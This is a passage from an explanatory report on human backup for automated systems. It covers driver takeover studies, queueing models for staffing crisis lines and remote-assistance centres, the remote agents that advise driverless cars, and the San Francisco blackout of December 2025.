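This does not mean that the drivers made it worse. While neither car changes speed, time-to-collision falls by one second every second, so a car that is still closing will often reach a new low before the brakes have had much effect. Wang and Zhou derive the condition for recovery. Time-to-collision starts to rise once the following car is slowing, relative to the car ahead, by more than:

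closing speed² ÷ gap

In the example above, this is 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.6 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. Wang and Zhou could compare 3,827 events, including those in which the car was no longer closing, and the minimum was lower afterwards in 62.5% of them. They also note that nobody can tell from the recordings what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

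Even so, the data show that the danger continues for some time after the driver's first input. In takeovers that involved braking, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than about 2 seconds to resolve and that a quarter took more than 5 seconds. These drivers had chosen when to take over. A driver who had been watching a film would presumably need at least as much time after touching the controls, which supports adding a generous buffer to the time budget.

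The recordings also include cases where the software may not have recognised the problem. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more dangerous events and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle was plainly visible on video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or did not match it. The recordings do not show which component was at fault. A Level 3 car that failed to register a vehicle in this way might send no takeover request, and the driver might not be looking.

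The drivers in ADAS-TO are probably not typical. The recordings come from cars running software based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system that enthusiasts install themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, this software only recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. The researchers made some of the recordings themselves around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. People who install such software probably know more than most about what driver assistance cannot do, and may intervene earlier. They may also be more willing to wait to see whether the system can handle a situation. Five drivers accounted for about a quarter of the takeovers in one of Wang and Zhou's analyses.

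### Level 3 cars that people have bought

The most useful evidence would come from owners of Level 3 cars, who receive real takeover requests after months of getting used to the system. Honda has sold such cars in Japan, BMW in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz in Germany and parts of the United States. But Hua and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that little was known about how safe these systems were in real use or what part they played in collisions. None of the experiments described here measured takeovers by these owners, so their response times remain unknown.

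More data may be slow to arrive. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work. However, a UN regulation still in draft in 2025 would require manufacturers to report safety information after their cars go on sale.

Without such records, anyone setting a time budget has to combine studies with quite different gaps:

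| Type of evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Response to a request when a crash is seconds away | Physical danger |
| Hidden driver on a test track | Response to a request, then to a staged hazard | Ordinary traffic and motorway speeds |
| Hidden driver on a public road | Response to a request in real traffic | Staged emergencies |
| Recordings from private Level 2 cars | How a conflict develops when drivers step in themselves | Takeover time, because there is no request |
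| Records from customers' Level 3 cars | Response to real requests after long use | Conditions that researchers can control |

The hidden-driver method also has its own weakness because participants are never alone. In Gothenburg they could see the head and shoulders of the person in the back seat, whom the researchers described as a safety driver. This may have encouraged participants to look away for longer, and one looked away for about five minutes.

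Being observed can also make people more careful. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud during tests in Dutch traffic jams. The assessors mostly kept watching the road, even though the researchers had told them they did not have to.

People are unlikely to fall asleep, leave the driver's seat or arrive drunk when a researcher is in the car. Hua and colleagues found all three behaviours in research on how people misuse automated driving, and any of them could make a driver miss a 10-second takeover deadline.

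## How many people a shared backup needs

The cars in these experiments never had to wait for a driver to become free. Driverless taxis and people who contact crisis lines rely on shared backup, so their wait depends on how many requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many people are on duty.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, connects these quantities. The mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed much of it in the early twentieth century while working for the Copenhagen Telephone Company, and call-centre managers still use his formulas to schedule staff.

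### Why small teams need more slack

Suppose a helpline receives 8 calls an hour and each takes 30 minutes, including the notes that the counsellor writes afterwards. The calls bring in four hours of work every hour, enough to keep four people busy on average. This is the offered load:

offered load (R) = arrival rate (λ) × average handling time (S) = 8 × 0.5 = 4

utilisation = R ÷ number of people on duty (N)

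With five counsellors on duty, utilisation is 80%, but callers may still have to wait because calls don't arrive at even intervals. Six people may ring within ten minutes, and the time a counsellor spent idle an hour earlier can't be used to answer them.

The Erlang C formula, which Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe as the most widely used model in the industry, gives the chance C that a new caller finds everyone busy:

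C = Y ÷ (X + Y)

X = the sum of Rᵏ ÷ k! for every k from 0 to N − 1

Y = (Rᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − R)

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. X represents all the situations in which at least one counsellor is free, and Y those in which none is. For five counsellors and a load of 4, X is 34.3 and Y is 42.7, so C is about 55%. The mean wait, counting callers who get through immediately as zero, is:

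mean wait = C × S ÷ (N − R)

This is about 17 minutes. If a helpline has ten times as many calls and ten times as many counsellors, its utilisation is still 80%, but only 9% of callers wait and the mean wait is 16 seconds. The table shows both cases and the effect of adding people to the small team.

| People on duty | Offered load | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
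| 5 | 4 | 80% | 55% | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | 28% | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 14% | 81 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 6% | 27 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | 2% | 9 seconds |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 9% | 16 seconds |

Small and large teams differ even more in how often callers face long waits than in the average wait. The share of callers who wait longer than a time t is C × e^(−(N − R)t/S). About one caller in five waits more than half an hour when there are five counsellors, compared with about four in a million when there are 50.

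A helpline that cuts its night staff in proportion to the drop in calls can therefore move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Its managers might not notice, because each counsellor is as busy as during the day. To match the daytime wait, the night team needs nine people instead of five, and they will spend more than half their time waiting for calls. This makes night staffing expensive per call even if people work just as well at night.

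Small teams are also vulnerable to absences. If one of the 50 counsellors goes home ill, the mean wait rises from 16 to about 23 seconds. If one of the five goes home ill, the remaining four have exactly as much work as they can do, and in this model the queue tends to grow without limit.

The formula assumes that calls arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that the counsellors take them in order, and that nobody hangs up. It also assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are fairly short and a few are very long. The results are long-run averages, so a team that starts its shift with no queue will do better for a while.

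### The square-root rule

If there were always enough counsellors, the number who were busy would fluctuate around the load, R, with a standard deviation of √R. That is 2 people for a load of 4 and 6.3 for a load of 40. The team of five has one spare person, or half a standard deviation, while the team of 50 has ten, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The same percentage of spare staff protects a larger team better because random fluctuations grow more slowly than the load.

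The square-root staffing rule uses this to set the number of people:

N = R + β√R

β is the number of swings that the spare staff should cover. In a large pool, the chance of waiting depends almost entirely on β:

C ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + βΦ(β) ÷ φ(β))

Φ(β) is the area under a standard bell curve up to β, and φ(β) is the height of the curve at β. If β is 1, about 22% of callers wait. The approximation works well for small teams too. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, calculate that the exact figure is 27% for ten people and 24% for 100.

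With β at 1, a load of 4 needs 6 people, 50% more than the load, but a load of 400 needs 420, only 5% more. According to Gans and colleagues, the Copenhagen Telephone Company was using a rule of this kind by 1913. They also report tests in which the rule's staffing level rarely differed from the best one by more than one person.

But the rule protects only against chance fluctuations around a correct forecast. Gans and colleagues warn that if managers plan for 95% utilisation and get 5% more calls than expected, utilisation rises to 99.75%. In a team of 400, that reduces the number of spare people from 20 to one. A forecasting error of a few percent can therefore use up all the slack in a large, efficient pool.

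One correction adds the forecast's uncertainty to the formula, which becomes N = R + β√(R + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the load forecast. If the forecast for the 50-person helpline is typically off by 10, the helpline needs 59 people at the same β of about 1.6. Even this may be too few, because Gans and colleagues cite tests by Ross in which a formula of this form consistently gave staffing levels that were too low.

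### What happens in a spike

Suppose calls to the 50-person helpline double from 80 to 160 an hour when all the counsellors are already busy. Each finishes two calls an hour, so together they can handle 100. Erlang C no longer applies, because it requires the load to be smaller than the number of people. But the backlog is easy to calculate:

growth of the backlog = 160 − 100 = 60 callers an hour

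wait after one hour = 60 ÷ 100 hours = 36 minutes

This assumes that nobody gives up. Demand has doubled, but a new caller's wait is more than 130 times the usual average.

Callers still face long waits after the spike ends. When calls fall back to 80 an hour, the counsellors can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so they need three hours to clear it. Someone who calls two hours after the spike ends still waits 12 minutes. The backlog from a two-hour spike would take six hours to clear.

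Calculations like this ignore randomness, but they can be very accurate during an overload. Gans and colleagues show a simulation of ten people serving a queue in which arrivals jumped from 10 to 110 an hour for two hours. The average queue length closely matched a simple calculation of this kind that also allowed for people leaving the queue and trying again.

The larger team has no advantage here. If calls to the five-person team double from 8 to 16 an hour, the team can handle only 10, so its backlog grows by 6 an hour and someone who calls after one hour also waits 36 minutes. A large pool evens out random variation between callers, but a rise that affects all of them still causes delays unless the pool has spare staff in proportion.

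### The people who hang up

In practice some callers give up. The Swedish engineer Conny Palm extended Erlang's model by giving each caller a random limit on how long they will wait, and researchers now call this version Erlang A, for abandonment. Its queue never grows without limit, because more people leave as it gets longer.

*The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) compares the two models for a centre with 50 staff, 48 calls a minute and an average call of one minute. If nobody hangs up, the mean wait is 20.8 seconds. If callers are willing to wait two minutes on average, 3.1% hang up and the mean wait falls to 3.7 seconds. Removing 3.1% of calls at random would reduce the mean wait only from 20.8 to 8.8 seconds. Abandonment shortens the wait more because people leave when the queue is longest, which is when having fewer calls helps most.

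A shop can treat the shorter waits that result from callers hanging up as a reason to employ fewer people, but on a crisis line those callers are people in distress who didn't get help. Suppose callers during the one-hour spike are willing to wait 30 minutes on average, with exponentially distributed limits. Of the 160 who ring, about 100 reach a counsellor, 34 hang up and 26 are still waiting at the end of the hour. A new caller who stays on the line would then wait less than 13 minutes, compared with 36 if nobody had hung up.

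Average time to answer covers only answered contacts, so it leaves out the 34 who hung up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out the absurd result that a manager who wanted the shortest average wait among answered calls should always answer the newest call first. Earlier callers would wait until they gave up, and their waits would not be counted.

An average time to answer therefore means little without the answer rate. If a manager has to choose one measure of performance, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn recommend the share of callers who hang up before anyone answers. But people who hang up may ring again, so someone who gives up twice and then gets through may appear in the records as three calls, two of them abandoned.

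### When every machine asks at once

Erlang's assumption that requests are independent is often reasonable for telephone calls, since one customer's lost bank card has nothing to do with another's. But van Leeuwaarden and colleagues note that demand usually varies more than this assumption implies, even in ordinary service systems. Requests from machines are likely to vary even more, because thousands of machines can run the same software and meet the same obstacle. A power cut had this effect on driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, and news events can send a surge of people to helplines.

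A simple calculation shows how much grouping matters. If requests always arrive in groups of b, and handling times are exponential, the typical swing in the number of busy helpers is no longer √R:

typical swing = √(R × (b + 1) ÷ 2)

For a load of 40 and groups of 20, the swing is 20.5 people instead of 6.3. Keeping the same margin of 1.6 swings would take about 72 helpers instead of 50. The number of requests per month is the same in both cases, so a company that bases its staffing on monthly totals would miss the need for more helpers.

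In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed the mathematics of remote centres that support driverless cars when requests for help arrive in large groups. In one design they considered, software simulates several situations that a car might soon face and sends each one to a different helper, so one car's request occupies many people. They found that remote centres would still need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car, but that grouped arrivals have a pronounced effect on performance. They also mention that one request can make another more likely. For example, a stopped car might block the road, so the car behind it asks for help too.

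In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a United States in which all driving is automated and each car needs five minutes of remote help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California handed over control in 2018. Using the Erlang C queueing formula, Goodall estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the entire country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment, and a police lockdown could stop them all at once.

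Goodall's comparison understates the problem. With about 12 million vehicles on the road nationally, his figures imply that about 2,400 operators would be busy on average, and most of the 19,072 would be off shift at any given time. If 2,500 were on duty and helped only Boston, the last car would wait nearly five hours. Even if all 19,072 came in, it would wait about 35 minutes.

Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, pose a similar risk when they refer decisions to people. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates programming agents that pass difficult work to human developers. Referrals become more frequent as the code accumulates shortcuts that make later work harder, but the simulation still draws the number in each work period from a Poisson distribution, which treats referrals as independent events. It therefore leaves out the possibility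 that a faulty update confuses all the agents at once.

### What a service can do about overload

**Reserve staff** add capacity directly. To handle 160 calls an hour with its usual margin, the 50-person helpline would need about 94 people, 44 of them in reserve. Gans and colleagues describe a method by Jongbloed and Koole that sizes a regular team for most levels of demand and an on-call team for rarer ones. Managers choose how often even the combined team may fall short. Somebody has to pay the reserves to be available, and the backlog reaches 30 callers if they need half an hour to log on. Recruiting during the spike would be too slow, since hiring and training can take two or three months.

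An **overflow pool**, in which several teams share their calls, is much cheaper because it needs no extra counsellors. If ten five-person teams, each with a load of 4, merge into the 50-person pool, the mean wait falls from 17 minutes to 16 seconds, because callers no longer wait for one team while a counsellor in another is idle. The teams need compatible systems and enough training to answer each other's calls, and local knowledge may suffer. Sharing works well for a night-time shortage in one place, but if the same event doubles demand for all ten teams, everyone is back to a 36-minute wait.

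With a **priority queue**, the service decides who waits. Suppose 16 of the 160 callers an hour are in immediate danger and go to the front. One of the 50 counsellors becomes free every 36 seconds on average, so these callers should usually get through within a minute or so. The others share the remaining capacity of 84 calls an hour, so one who joins after an hour waits about 43 minutes instead of 36. The longer wait seems well worth it if the service can identify the urgent cases, but a crisis line may not know how much danger somebody is in until a counsellor has talked to them.

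**Call-backs** spare people the time on hold, but the 60 callers in the backlog still need 30 hours of counselling in total, and the last of them might not get a call until three hours after the spike ends. That delay is fine for a billing question but dangerous for a suicidal person, who may not answer the phone by then. Call-backs also don't help when a car is blocking a junction.

**Sending fewer requests to people** would stop the backlog from growing if software could handle 60 of the 160 requests. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) studies how a service can learn which requests to leave to a chatbot and which to pass to its limited staff. The main danger is that the software keeps a request that needed a person. That request never enters the queue, so the mistake makes waiting times look better.

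Giving the helpers AI tools may not reduce waits either. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI assistance can shorten the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait, and that it can let an overloaded team keep up only if it reduces the total human attention required. One possible reason for the longer waits is that handling times become more variable. A common approximation, which Gans and colleagues attribute to Kingman, multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. Suppose a tool cuts the five-person team's average call from 30 to 28 minutes, but a few calls become very long because the counsellor has to correct the tool's mistakes, which raises c² from 1 to 3. The mean wait then rises from 17 to about 20 minutes.

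Helpers can also **take several requests at once**. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested remote operators who guided automated vehicles through road works and found this feasible within limits. The operators were more satisfied with two requests than with one, but they were alert and rested. Most queueing models, including Erlang's, assume that people work equally well however long the queue is. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) acknowledges this limitation and suggests modelling fatigue, so that too many requests would cause mistakes as well as delays.

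Finally, the operator can **slow down the automated service**. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. If requests exceed that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, bases the limit on the time available before an action becomes irreversible. If no person can respond within that time, the system refuses the action.

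Slowing the service reduces requests to the backup, but users then lose some or all of the service when demand is highest. An agent's payment can usually wait until morning. A taxi company can stop accepting new passengers, but it still has to deal with the cars already on the road. A crisis line has no similar option, because its callers are in danger whether or not it slows its service.

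## Remote helpers for driverless cars in ordinary service

Much of what the public knows about the remote helpers for driverless vehicles comes from seven companies' letters to US senator Edward Markey. He sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026, and all of them had replied by the end of March. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo objected to a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Its agents deal with one car's request, typically for a few seconds, and then wait for the next.

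### How a car gets advice

A Waymo car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could continue without help. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. According to Waymo's letter, the work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before sending a proposed plan. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blocked pick-up area.

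The car then compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and can reject it or wait. In one example from Waymo, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross its path, then went once the road was clear.

While it waits for an agent, the car keeps making its own decisions, and Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. For example, a car might send a request because a van has stopped in front of it, and the van might drive off before an agent answers.

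Agents also deal with the aftermath of crashes. A Waymo car in Santa Monica braked by itself but still hit a student, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Where advice ends and driving begins

In remote driving, a remote operator steers, accelerates and brakes the car. In the steps that experts set out for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator assesses the situation, sends driving commands, guides the car back to a safe state and watches it until the connection ends. The operator is therefore occupied with one car throughout, while an agent who answers a question can then move on to another car.

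Tesla permits remote driving only as a last resort. It allows this because a badly placed car would otherwise have to wait for emergency services or a Tesla employee to move it. An operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. This limit is consistent with the view of Cummings and colleagues, cited in *Introducing ROADS*, that a remote takeover is reasonable below 10 mph or once the car has pulled over. They warned that it would be unsafe for a remote operator to take over a fast-moving car within seconds.

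Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes fairly close. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

### Network delay and response time

In public debate about remote helpers, people often confuse network delay with response time. Network delay, or latency, is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote centre. Response time also includes the wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to look, think and answer.

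Waymo's median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A round trip to the Philippines therefore takes about a fifth of a second longer than one to a US centre, which would be 2% of a 10-second exchange.

The same delay matters much more for remote driving. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 6 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the operator sees it that far behind its real position. A better network can shorten the delay. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a remote-driving test between two Hungarian cities with a round trip of about 30 milliseconds, or 120 milliseconds including delays from software and the car's controls.

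*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, compares their network delays. May Mobility reported delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction. The report's conclusion criticises variation in "response times", although these figures do not measure how quickly anyone responded. The report also acknowledges that no research has established how much network delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

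Markey had asked how long a car waits until a human begins to deal with its request, both on average and at worst. Only Waymo gave even a rough answer. It said the average time from a request to the delivery of advice was "a matter of seconds", including network delay and the agent's work. Motional considers the time taken to connect and resolve a request when it evaluates its agents, but its letter gives no figures.

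Waymo's average presumably covers only requests that ended in advice, leaving out those that the car resolved while it was still waiting. The average could therefore look short even if agents were slow to reach many requests. A helpline's average time to answer has the same weakness when it leaves out callers who hang up, although a car resolving its own request is a good outcome for the passenger. "A matter of seconds" also doesn't indicate how long the slowest responses took.

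### What 70 agents can handle

Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. Waymo's letter to Markey lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, but it includes both the number of agents and the fleet size.

The ratio is a poor guide to how busy the agents are. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the offered load, because all seven refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. Judging whether 70 people are enough requires knowing how many requests reach them. Waymo argues, reasonably, that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves.

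Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the rate of help requests. Its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. If each took three minutes, the limit would be one for every 17 miles. The real rate must be lower than the limit, but it could be anywhere from slightly to a hundred times lower.

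Requests may be fairly common. At the rate in Goodall's national estimate, which came from Waymo's test cars in 2018, 3,000 cars driving around the clock would keep fewer than one agent busy on average. Waymo has more agents than that. It may keep a large reserve, and its agents do small jobs that a test driver would never have recorded, but these seem unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Of the 70 agents, only a senior US-based team can take the most complex cases, such as collisions and dealings with the police. About half of Waymo's agents are in the United States, so this team probably has at most 35 people on duty. A serious incident could overload it while other agents are idle.

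According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of available taxis. This should work well when requests rise gradually. Managing the load is harder when many cars already on the road need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### Whether safety depends on a prompt answer

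The companies argue that a slow response is inconvenient but not dangerous. Aurora requires its lorries to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox's cars can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, so its staff do not have to respond in real time to prevent a collision. Motional's cars stay stopped if an agent cannot solve the problem, and the company may send someone to them.

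The argument is convincing for collision avoidance, because no remote worker could reliably brake for a child who runs into the road, and these systems do not depend on remote workers to do so. The argument is weaker for a car that has stopped in a bad place. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which driverless cars got into trouble. In many, emergency workers had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. While a firefighter is doing that, the remote helper's response time matters to people outside the car.

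The car also has to choose a safe place to stop, and it does so with the same software that has just failed to interpret the scene. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a situation the car cannot manage could itself carry an unreasonable risk.

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed bad advice on 12 January 2026, although the companies also argue that their cars will reject it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, as Texas law requires.

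A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them following the Waymo car, but nobody crashed.

The agent's answer was wrong, so a faster one would not have helped. Distance is also an unlikely explanation, since the agent was in the United States and the stop arms stayed out throughout. Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That is possible if the connection was far worse than usual, but an ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly have hidden a signal that lasted this long. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its account.

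The case shows a gap in the companies' assurance. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. Here the car had asked the agent about a fact that its own system could not confirm, so it had little basis for overruling the answer, and the road ahead may well have been physically clear.

The car might have misbehaved even without the agent. Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses after slowing or stopping for them. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that the US road safety regulator was examining whether the software update had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. The regulator has not yet determined what caused the incidents, and bad advice may have played no part in many of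 them.

### How long it takes to understand the scene

A remote agent first sees a scene when the request arrives. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, measured how long people then needed. Their 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job, and sat at a prototype workstation with seven screens. Each handled three kinds of request from a simulated shuttle bus, first with no other task and then while doing a spoken version of the n-back memory task.

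| Request | Time to accept it | Time to resolve it | Time to resolve it with the harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the bus can drive through a puddle | 7.1 s | 33.4 s | 34.0 s |
| Plot a path around a parked vehicle | 7.6 s | 50.8 s | 54.3 s |
| Choose a new route at a road closure | 6.4 s | 46.3 s | 54.1 s |

Without the memory task, the whole response took 40 to 58 seconds on average, even though participants were sitting at the desk with nothing else to do. Accepting the request alone took longer than an average driver takes to resume control of a car.

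The harder memory task slowed participants by about 7 seconds compared with the easier one. Neither version made them significantly slower than having no memory task, but participants always did the trials without a memory task first, so they had more practice when they began the trials with one. The experiment therefore probably understates how much a second task slows people down.

These times are much longer than Waymo's "matter of seconds", but both could be accurate. Waymo's agents are trained and do the job every day, and many of the requests they get may need only a one-word answer. Schrank's participants had just learned to use the workstation and had to work through several steps.

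Answering very quickly is also risky, because people need time to form a full picture of traffic. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reviews experiments on how long this takes. People who watched short videos of a three-lane road needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the cars' positions and at least 20 seconds to judge their relative speeds. In another study, drivers took around 8 seconds to notice developing hazards. An agent who answers within 3 seconds can probably identify a single object but may know little about what is happening around it.

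Mutzenich (2022) found in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that people understood a remote scene less well when they had rear-view video as well as the front camera. In a separate experiment, participants made faster and more accurate decisions with a virtual-reality headset than with an ordinary screen.

### How many cars one person can manage

Performance gets worse when one person helps several cars at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 participants guided between one and four simulated cars through road works. All the requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. They rated their workload at 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one car and 9.5 with four. With more cars, they also missed more requests and left stopped cars unattended for longer.

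The participants' steering guidance deteriorated less than one might expect with four cars rather than one. Average deviation from the middle of the lane per car rose by about 25%. Total deviation was about four times as high, but there were also four times as many cars. The satisfaction scores are confusing. They were higher with two requests than with one, but the results section treats lower scores as better, which would mean that participants were less satisfied with two requests.

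The interface made a large difference. Participants did best when they picked from several paths the car suggested, and worst when they drew the path with a mouse, especially with four cars. This result supports designs like Motional's, in which the car proposes a plan. But the experiment had no network delay, and the participants were young and played video games for about 13 hours a week on average.

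Watching cars is a different job from answering their requests. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) had 24 people monitor three, five, seven or nine simulated cars and identify those that needed help from a separate operator. Participants monitored best with five to seven cars and could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to interfere unnecessarily.

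Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to one agent is possible because its agents do not monitor the fleet. At five to seven cars per person, watching 3,000 cars would take about 430 to 600 people at a time, instead of 70, but they might notice a car in trouble that had not sent a request for help.

It is uncertain how often they would. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), Bogg and Birrell describe the same experiment in more detail. Each car displayed a message giving its reason for stopping and whether it needed help. When a car asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left it alone 94% of the time. They were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still, whether or not it needed help, and more than half of their unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. A monitor who relies this heavily on the car's message could easily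 miss a car that wrongly reports that it needs no help.

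## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo's remote agents usually give advice within seconds, but on Saturday 20 December 2025 they fell so far behind that cars waited at junctions across San Francisco. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights had gone out. This is the clearest public case of a single event overwhelming backup staff shared by many cars, because the company and the city both gave written accounts to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's driverless taxi services.

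### What happened that day

Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city gave its own two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
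| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's emergency line | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars | SFMTA |
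| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first few hours of the blackout. The city's records suggest at least some problems before 5 pm, but one blocked road and some early phone calls do not amount to an overload.

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive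 and asked the company to take the cars off the road.

Suspending the service stopped new bookings but did not end the disruption. Hundreds of cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, probably past more dark signals. A backlog also takes time to clear after demand falls, which may be another reason reports peaked after 6 pm.

### Why the cars asked for help and waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to proceed, and waited at the junction for the answer.

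Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says it worked well in smaller outages. With a small fleet, the extra questions added little work. In December, hundreds of cars were reaching one dark signal after another, and each signal could prompt another question.

Waymo's cars normally resolve most requests for help before an agent answers, but they were less likely to do so when the request was about a dark traffic light, because the light stayed out.

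It is less clear why the surge came at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the scale of the blackout became a problem as the outage continued into the evening. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, which may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge, but that is only a guess.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here because the cars followed their software, which included a rule that made hundreds of them depend on the same small group of people at the same time.

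In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis in images from the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. A car that has received an agent's answer still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for one, so agents may need to free the cars in a particular order. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays much longer than a shortage of agents alone would have.

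He also considered that the power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless connections, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later description of a backlog makes both explanations less likely as the main cause.

Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that does this while it waits for advice is arguably closer to Level 3 than to Level 4.

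### How many cars stopped

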